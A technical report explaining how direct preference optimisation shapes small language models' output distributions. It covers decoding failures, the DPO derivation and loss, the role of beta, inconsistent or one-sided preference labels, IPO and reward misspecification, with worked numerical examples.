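# Direct preference optimisation for steering small language models toward a target distribution

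## How does a language model produce an answer, and where can it go wrong?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training. The trainer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks the better answer in each pair. An optimiser then changes the model's weights so that the better kind of answer becomes more probable relative to the worse kind. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO saves computation by omitting the scoring model.

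For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and separate software picks one. Researchers who work on preference training call the model, viewed this way, the *policy*. The *target distribution* is the set of probabilities that the trainer wants the policy to assign.

### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries. At each step the network condenses the text so far into a single vector, 2,560 numbers long in this model. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and the inner product of the two vectors is the token's *logit*, a raw score that can be any real number. The *softmax* turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates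 each logit and divides by the total:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. Every token also has a probability above zero, however absurd it would be at that point in the text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains both properties.

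Once the software has picked a token, it appends that token to the text and the network computes a fresh set of logits. This continues until the software picks a marker for the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

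These products shrink quickly as an answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.35, and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. Practitioners usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which avoids very small numbers.

### Picking a token

The rule for choosing tokens from these probabilities is called *decoding*. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, usually after dividing every logit by the *temperature* ($T$). A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

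*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual errors, includes the question of which band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. Suppose only four tokens could begin the answer, each band's name is one token, and the logits are the invented values below.

| Next token | Logit | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
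| Oasis | 3 | 100% | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| Blur | 2 | 0% | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| Pulp | 1 | 0% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| Suede | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their ranking. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

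Both rules have drawbacks. Greedy decoding is repeatable, but it maximises the probability of only the next token and tends to produce flat or repetitive text. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the model's distribution exactly, including its long tail of bad tokens. Aboulalaâ roughly calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it depends on it. Developers therefore cut off the tail before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. For Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen recommends temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 depending on the task. It also recommends a presence penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, for everything except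 precise coding.

### Where the probabilities come from

Most of what a model can do comes from *pretraining*. Developers take a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that each token that really came next receives a high probability. Statisticians know this as maximum likelihood. It is equivalent to minimising the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the distribution of the training text and that of the model. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ the KL divergence is

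$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because the order matters. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the T = 1 column of the table to the T = 0.5 column is about 0.21, while in the other direction it is about 0.14. In pretraining, the distribution of the text comes first, as $P$. The loss therefore rises steeply where the model gives almost no probability to something that does occur, and much less where it gives a little probability to things that never occur, which is one reason for the long tail.

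Nothing in this objective refers to truth. "High probability therefore means typical, not correct," as Aboulalaâ puts it.

The next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), applies the same next-token objective to a much smaller collection of prompts with good answers, so that the model learns to respond to a question rather than continue it with more questions. SFT gives the model only answers to imitate, while a *preference pair* adds a counterexample. Each pair consists of a prompt, a *chosen* answer and a *rejected* one. DPO trains on these pairs with a loss that compares the model with a fixed copy of itself, the *reference policy*. KL divergence is the usual measure of how much the two differ.

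### What counts as small

Researchers have not agreed on how large a "small" language model can be. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), a paper on physics teaching in poorer regions, notes definitions with upper limits of 3, 7 and 24 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead proposes that a model is small if it runs on ordinary consumer hardware fast enough to serve one user. By that test, most models under 10 billion parameters counted as small in 2025. This report focuses on models with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters.

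The main reason to use small models is that they need fewer resources. According to the same paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model instead of one with 70 to 175 billion cuts delay, energy use and computation by a factor of 10 to 30, and fine-tuning takes a few hours on a graphics processor. It is a position paper that argues for small models, so its figures deserve some caution, though there is little dispute that small models use less. Small models can also run on a phone or a local machine. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark of models under 2 billion parameters, cites earlier work on the drawbacks of remote models, which bring delays, need a connection and raise privacy problems.

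They also fail more often, and partly in different ways.

### One question, four failures

A small model answering the Boardwalk question under greedy decoding might state that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester, then repeat that statement until the output reaches the software's length limit. This is a *repetition loop*. Once the text contains a repeated sentence, another repetition becomes more probable, which makes the loop hard to leave.

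Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how common this is in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used problems from a high-school mathematics contest, drew 20 responses per problem at each temperature, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units) appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the much larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. These percentages do not apply to short factual answers, because contest problems call for far longer outputs than a question about a band.

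A second model names Oasis but still fails because its answer is in the wrong format. Suppose a program has asked for the answer in JSON, a text format that software can read, and the model wraps its JSON in the code fences that people use to display code on web pages. The program cannot parse the result. This failure is called a *broken format*. *Less Is More* (2026), a report on putting small models into a mobile game, lists code fences, field names translated into another language, and responses that stop halfway through a token as examples.

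In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems. Without any instruction about format, the models solved 77% to 85% of the problems but never produced valid JSON, which the prompt had not requested. When a short prompt asked for JSON, Gemma 2 9B solved 88% of the problems but put every answer inside code fences, so its usable output stayed at 0%. Usable output reached 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

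A third model returns clean JSON that names the wrong band, say Blur. But if a tester gives the same model the opening of an encyclopaedia article about Oasis and lets it continue, it fills in the Boardwalk correctly. The fact is in the weights, but the model did not retrieve it when asked the question. The direction of the question alone can cause this. Calderon and colleagues describe models that can say where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk.

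The fourth model also answers Blur, and no test detects the fact in any form. Perhaps the training text never mentioned it, or the model was too small to retain it. The output can look as confident as before, because the softmax has to distribute 100% of the probability among the possible next tokens, and the name of another British band from the 1990s is a typical continuation.

This last case is common for small models. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 neither reproduced nor otherwise knew 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Someone training a 1-billion-parameter model to get more facts right will therefore mostly be dealing with facts it does not know, at least when the facts are as specific as these.

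Three terms cover the four cases. A *decoding error* is a bad output from a model that has a realistic chance of producing a good one with different sampling or wording. Loops and broken formats are usually decoding errors. A *recall failure* is a wrong answer about a fact that tests show the model has stored. *Missing knowledge* is a fact or skill that no test finds in the model. This last term depends on the quality of the tests, since they can all miss a fact that is present. The first two terms overlap. If a second sample or a reworded question produces Oasis, the recall failure was also a decoding error.

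### Decoding faults and model faults

Loops and broken formats, like wrong facts, stem at least partly from the model, because decoding only exposes probabilities that training produced. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that temperature alters how widely the software explores the distribution but does not change the model's knowledge.

A small student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning and propose a mechanism. For example, at one point in a chain of reasoning, the correct next step might follow in 70% of the training examples and a return to the start in the other 30%. Returning to the start is easy to learn. If the model cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones, maximum likelihood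 spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding always picks it.

They then trained small networks from scratch on an artificial path-finding task with this structure, and the loops appeared. Raising the temperature to 1 broke most of them, but in one version of the task the network's responses still averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The researchers retrained these networks after a reader found a fault in the code, and their main conclusions held. They call raising the temperature a stopgap when the errors in learning are large. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how closely the artificial task matches real models.

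The evidence on output formats is more mixed. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 hand-made tasks that required structured output. Four of the five broke the required format on one to three tasks. The same failures appeared at three temperatures, so resampling would not have helped much. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would violate the format, brought all five models to 100% valid output without changing their weights. However, it could not add content that a model had missed. One task called for a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search under every decoding method. The set of tasks was small, and constrained decoding can do harm elsewhere. In arithmetic tests by Galeone and colleagues, it left Gemma with correct and usable answers to only 15%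 of the problems.

A better prompt helped the same model far more. Galeone and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the instructions over several rounds, and Gemma's share of correct and usable answers rose from 0% to 87%. By the definition above, the code fences were a decoding error, even though Gemma had produced them every time under the original prompt.

The table shows that a small difference in logits can separate the two kinds of fault. If the top two logits were swapped, so that Blur had 3 and Oasis had 2, greedy decoding would give the wrong band every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 would give the right one in about 24% of draws. An engineer could change the decoding rule to sampling, but many answers would still be wrong. A trainer could instead change the weights until Oasis has the higher logit again, which is the kind of change that DPO tries to make.

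## What distribution does direct preference optimisation aim at?

To put Oasis back above Blur, a trainer has to decide how probable each answer should be and find data that produces those probabilities. DPO starts from the reference policy and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that increases with its reward, so probability shifts from answers with low rewards to answers with high ones. The rewards depend on how often one answer beats another in the preference pairs, not just on which one wins more often.

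*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derived the method from the objective already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The objective and its optimum

Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ gives a reward to every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

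The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. β sets the size of the penalty per unit of KL divergence. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest reward, even where that reward was a mistake. The policy comes first in this divergence, whereas the model comes second in pretraining, so the penalty is largest where the policy favours answers that have almost no probability under the reference.

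The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Both terms therefore fit into one average:

$$-\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values do not add up to 1, but dividing by their total $Z(x)$ turns it into one:

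$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalised.

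For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the normaliser drops out:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

In the target distribution, the log-probability gap between two answers equals their gap under the reference model plus their reward gap divided by β. The answer with the higher reward can therefore still be less probable if the reference model gave it a low enough probability relative to the other. An answer with a reference probability close to zero needs a very large reward to become likely.

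The formula gives the optimum exactly, but computing it is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With Qwen3.5-4B's vocabulary, there are about $10^{54}$ sequences of just ten tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy in many small steps.

### From rewards to preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the same formula for the reward:

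$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every reward function has an optimal policy, and this equation recovers the reward from that policy, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Changing the constant, for example by adding 5 to the reward of every answer, would leave $\pi^*$ unchanged.

Preference data enter through the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a single score and that the difference between two scores fixes how often one answer beats the other:

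$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and certainty would take an infinite difference. Substituting the expression for the reward puts $\beta \log Z(x)$ on both sides of the subtraction, where it cancels. What remains, written here without the prompt, contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate:

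$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

### The loss and its gradient

The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts the weights θ until the formula predicts the labels as well as possible. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

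$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The quantity $\hat{r}$ is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that are more probable under the trained model than under the reference, and negative for those that are less probable. The average runs over the dataset, so training needs no new samples. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on preference training, implements the loss in four lines of code.

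An optimiser moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket sets the direction of the step, which favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the current prediction is. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.1 for a pair that the implicit rewards order correctly with 90% confidence, and 0.9 for a pair that they order wrongly with the same confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. The β in front scales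 the step, and the β inside the implicit rewards determines how quickly the weight shrinks as the policy moves.

### The first experiments

The 2023 paper tested DPO on models that would all count as small today. GPT-2 Large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-J, with 6 billion, summarised Reddit posts, and Pythia-2.8B answered questions in a dialogue. The paper mainly compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

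On the film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO at its best temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In dialogue, DPO matched or beat generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which takes much more computation.

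GPT-4's verdicts depended on the wording of its instructions, and with one prompt it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The experiments also measured rewards, divergence from the reference and win rates, but not how close the trained policy came to $\pi^*$. The results are good evidence that DPO was a practical substitute for PPO on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that it reaches a distribution chosen in advance. According to Lambert, developers did not find data and settings that worked well until about autumn 2023, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made the method popular.

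### Starting from a wanted distribution

The derivation also works in reverse. A trainer who already knows the wanted distribution $q$ can put it in the place of $\pi^*$ and read off the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trainer wants 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

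| Answer | Reference | Target | Target ÷ reference | Reward at β = 1 | Reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −1.10 | −0.110 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

With β at 1, always answering B would give an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.37 for the target. But its KL divergence penalty would be 1.20, for a total of −0.36. The target's reward and penalty cancel exactly, so its total is 0, the highest any policy can reach. Staying at the reference would score −0.41.

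The Bradley-Terry model turns these rewards into the win rates that the preference data must show.

| Comparison | Win rate at β = 1 | Win rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 87.5% | 54.9% |
| C beats A | 75.0% | 52.7% |
| B beats C | 70.0% | 52.1% |

B's ratio of target to reference is seven times A's, so B must win $7^\beta$ comparisons for every one that A wins. At β = 1, B must win seven out of eight comparisons. At β = 0.1, it must win only about 55%, though the target is the same.

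In the row for C and A, C has to win three comparisons out of four even though the target makes A twice as probable as C. This is because the labels have to reflect how much each answer should gain or lose relative to the reference, and A should lose two thirds of its probability while C keeps all of its own. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. When DPO predicts that one answer beats another, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has risen since the reference, but the winner may still be the less probable of the two. People who compare answers usually judge which is better, so there is no reason to expect their votes to match the win rates for a particular $q$.

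*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) regards this as a flaw in DPO. It calls policies "undesirable" if they have moved towards the preferred answer but still favour the other one, and proposes extra constraints to rule them out. Those constraints are reasonable if the trainer wants the policy to favour the preferred answer. The paper also concludes that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the RLHF optimum favours the rejected answer, which seems too strong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues appear to assume that the same answer wins every time a given pair is compared. If each answer wins some of the comparisons, in the proportion that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the RLHF optimum, whichever answer that optimum favours.

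### What β changes

Lambert says that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference and a small β lets it move further away. This is correct when the rewards or the labels are fixed. When the target is fixed instead, β determines how strongly the labels must favour one response over the other, and a trainer who builds labels for one value of β but trains with another will train the model toward a different distribution.

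| Labels built for | β in training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 0.1 | about 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| β = 0.1 | 1 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 70% | 10% |

These are the exact minima of the loss, assuming unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. In the second row, the trainer divides the log-odds of an 87.5% win rate by 0.1 instead of 1, so the intended factor of 7 becomes 7¹⁰. In the third row, win rates close to 50% hardly move the policy.

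A small β also magnifies errors in the labels. If B's measured win rate over A is two percentage points too high, the odds of B against A at the optimum more than double at β = 0.1, but rise by only about a fifth at β = 1.

### Preferences that do not fit

Under the Bradley-Terry model, any two of the win rates in the example determine the third. B beats C with odds of 7 to 3 and C beats A with odds of 3 to 1, so B must beat A with odds of 7 to 1. If annotators preferred B to A only 80% of the time, no set of rewards would reproduce all three rates, even though the rates would still give the order B, C, A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 83% for B over A, 72% for C over A and 67% for B over C. At β = 1, DPO would then aim at roughly 25% for A, 64% for B and 11% for C.

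Wills and colleagues prove that, in general, a Bradley-Terry model exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of answers, as they do here when B beats A 87.5% of the time. They measure how badly real preferences violate this condition by averaging the squared sum over random triangles, and they use that average to bound the loss that DPO cannot eliminate. A larger network does not reduce this loss, because every policy gives each answer only one implicit reward.

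RLHF has the same problem when its reward model gives each answer a single score. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

### Labels that always favour one answer

That condition fails in a very common kind of dataset, where the trainer wants B to become more common and so labels B as the winner in every comparison with A. These labels do not encode a target of 70%.

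Let $u$ be B's implicit reward minus A's, and let $p$ be the share of comparisons that B wins. Averaged over the labels, the gradient's push towards B is proportional to $p - \sigma(u)$, where $\sigma(u)$ is the predicted win rate for B. If $p$ is 87.5%, the push shrinks to zero when the predicted win rate reaches 87.5%, and it reverses if the policy goes any further. If $p$ is 100%, the push never reaches zero, because $\sigma(u)$ is always below 1. The loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, and in the limit A's probability is zero.

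Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues published this criticism in an October 2023 preprint, a few months after DPO appeared. They show that if one answer is always preferred to another, the optimal probability of the other is zero for every value of β. The KL penalty in the original objective then has no effect on the optimum, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward. Lambert's remark that the dataset and β determine how far DPO moves from the reference therefore holds only if the labels are mixed.

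This can happen even when real preferences are not unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true win rate of 80% can look like 100% in a small sample. At the 87.5% win rate in the example, five independent votes would all go to B about half the time. With a single vote per pair, the result is always unanimous. Conversely, an answer that appears in the data only once or twice may lose each time by chance, which sends its optimal probability to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this second problem to be more common in practice, because language models have so many possible answers.

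They confirmed the effect in a simulation with three answers, a, b and c, and one comparison of each pair, in which a beat b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every penalty strength they tried, and ten repetitions gave nearly identical results. Each policy was a set of three adjustable numbers, not a language model. A real network shares its weights between prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can limit the gap, and so can a small model's limited capacity.

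Training also stops after a finite number of steps. In the three-answer example, the loss on the pair of A and B starts at 0.69. If the labels always favour B and β is 0.1, the policy reaches the intended odds of B against A when the loss has fallen only to 0.60. By the time it gives B a 99% chance of winning, those odds have grown by a factor of about $10^{20}$ since the start of training. Stopping early can prevent the extreme outcome, but the result then depends on when training stops, and the labels contain no information about when that should be.

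RLHF is usually less affected by one-sided labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to the separate reward model, which developers regularise and whose rewards never become infinite in practice. DPO removes the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

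The loss is lowest when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. If the data contain only A and B, and B always wins, IPO's target odds of B against A are 0.8 at β = 1 and 74 at β = 0.1. Reaching the example's odds of 3.5 would require a β of about 0.26. In the same simulation, a strong penalty kept IPO's policy close to the reference.

IPO prevents infinite gaps, but one-sided labels still do not encode the target. IPO aims for the same gap in every such pair, while the example needs a different one for each. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two answers but not how far each answer's own probability moves from the reference. Both answers in a pair can lose probability together, which is called likelihood displacement.

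### Preferences as information about the target

The derivation from RLHF treats preferences as evidence about a reward, but they can also be evidence about a distribution. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that an annotator has an implicit distribution $p^*$ over answers and picks the first of two answers with probability $p^*(y_1)/(p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2))$. This is the Bradley-Terry model in another notation. They prove that the best-fitting reward is then $\log p^*$ plus a constant, provided that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data. In a simulation, a small network recovered a distribution with two peaks from 32,768 comparisons of random numbers.

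At β = 1, the win rates for A, B and C correspond to an annotator whose distribution is 9%, 64% and 27%. A method that used $\log \pi$ as the reward, with no reference policy, would train the model to match that distribution. DPO multiplies these probabilities by the reference probabilities and normalises the result to get 20%, 70% and 10%.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, call the annotator's distribution in this case the *differential information distribution* (DID). Their definition starts from some property of an answer, such as being safe or mathematically correct, that does not depend on which model wrote it. Learning that an answer has the property changes the reference distribution into the target by Bayes' rule. The DID is the distribution of answers with that property when all answers were equally likely beforehand, and it is proportional to the ratio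 of target to reference:

$$\text{DID}(y) \propto \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

On this reading, preference pairs should describe the difference between the target and reference distributions, and the reference supplies the rest. Won and colleagues prove that if the labels follow the DID raised to the power β, DPO's implicit reward is the only form of reward, up to a constant, with which preference training recovers the target.

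The theory also yields a recipe for making such labels without an annotator. The trainer samples the chosen answer from the reference and the rejected answer from

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

For the example at β = 1, the rejected answers should be A in 88.7% of cases, B in 6.3% and C in 4.9%. Each sampled pair has a fixed winner, but the winner can differ between pairs with the same two answers. Among pairs that contain both A and B, B is the chosen answer in exactly 87.5% and A in the other 12.5%. At β = 0.1, the rejected answers come from a distribution close to the reference, with A at 64%, B at 26% and C at 10%.

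Won and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe requires the target policy, which is normally unknown. A trainer knows it if they have written down probabilities for a few short answers, but for open-ended text, nobody can list every possible answer and give each a target probability. The theory also assumes that every answer has a positive probability and that the dataset is large enough to cover all possible answers. Its assumption that chosen answers come from the reference is easier to approximate, since trainers often fine-tune the reference on those answers first.

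Won and colleagues first tested DPO on artificial data built to meet the assumptions, where it came closer to the target than four other preference methods. This confirms the algebra but does not show that ordinary datasets meet the assumptions. They then trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two instruction-following datasets, once with DPO's reward and once with $\beta \log \pi$. The version trained with DPO's reward got higher scores from a separate reward model. They interpret this as a sign that the labels encode a difference from the reference policy, but a simpler possible explanation is that the reference policy helps keep the text fluent.

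Won and colleagues also predict how training changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. Training should flatten the policy if the DID has higher entropy than the reference, and sharpen it if the DID has lower entropy. They link flattening to better instruction-following and sharpening to better factual answers. To test this, they compared DPO with DPO-PG, a variant that raises the probability of chosen answers without raising that of rejected ones. DPO-PG did better on a set of eight question-answering benchmarks and generally worse at following instructions. On one dataset, though, its win rate on the instruction-following test Arena-Hard was 19.6%, within the DPO runs' range of 18.5% to 23.4%. Entropy may not be the cause of these differences, because the two methods also update the weights differently. Won and colleagues describe the theoretical argument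 for the link as qualitative.

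## Why can training miss that distribution?

The optima in the previous section assume a policy that can represent any distribution and unlimited comparisons that cover every possible answer. A real model has a limited number of weights, and its training pairs cover a tiny fraction of the answers it could give. Training can miss the target because the model cannot represent the rewards behind it, because probability shifts from the labelled answers to others, or because the probabilities become too extreme. All three problems can occur in one training run, but their remedies differ.

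### Rewards that the model cannot express

Each setting of a network's weights produces one set of implicit rewards, and a network with a fixed number of weights can produce only some of the conceivable sets. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove what happens when the true rewards are not among them. DPO then settles on the rewards within reach that best predict the comparisons, by minimising

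$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\, D\big(P^*(a \succ b) \,\|\, P_\theta(a \succ b)\big)$$

Here $P^*$ is the true win rate, $P_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $n_{ab}$ is the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ in the data, so pairs compared more often count for more. If the model can express the true rewards, the weighting makes no difference, because every term can reach zero. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

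The paper's example has one prompt and three answers, called middle, best and worst, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 respectively. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the three answers probabilities in the ratio $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. A positive θ makes the middle answer more likely and the best one less likely, and a negative θ does the opposite. Both should be more likely than the worst answer because their rewards are higher, but no value of θ achieves this.

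Suppose almost all comparisons are between the middle and worst answers. Their rewards differ by 1, so the middle answer wins 73% of the time. The implicit rewards of these two answers differ by βθ, so DPO matches the win rate by setting βθ to 1. The table gives the exact results for β = 1.

| Policy | Middle (reward 2) | Best (reward 3) | Worst (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
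| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Optimum with no limit on the policy | 24% | 67% | 9% | 2.58 |
| RLHF with one parameter | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |

In the fourth row, the best answer has lost almost three quarters of its probability and the average reward is lower than before training, even though the labels were correct, the data was unlimited and the loss was minimised exactly. RLHF avoids this with the same single parameter if its reward model is accurate, because it maximises the average reward of the policy's own answers.

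The last row shows how much the failure depends on uneven data. If the other two pairs are equally common, the best answer loses probability only when comparisons between the middle and worst answers make up more than about 65% of the data. Sampling both answers from this reference would produce all three pairs about equally often.

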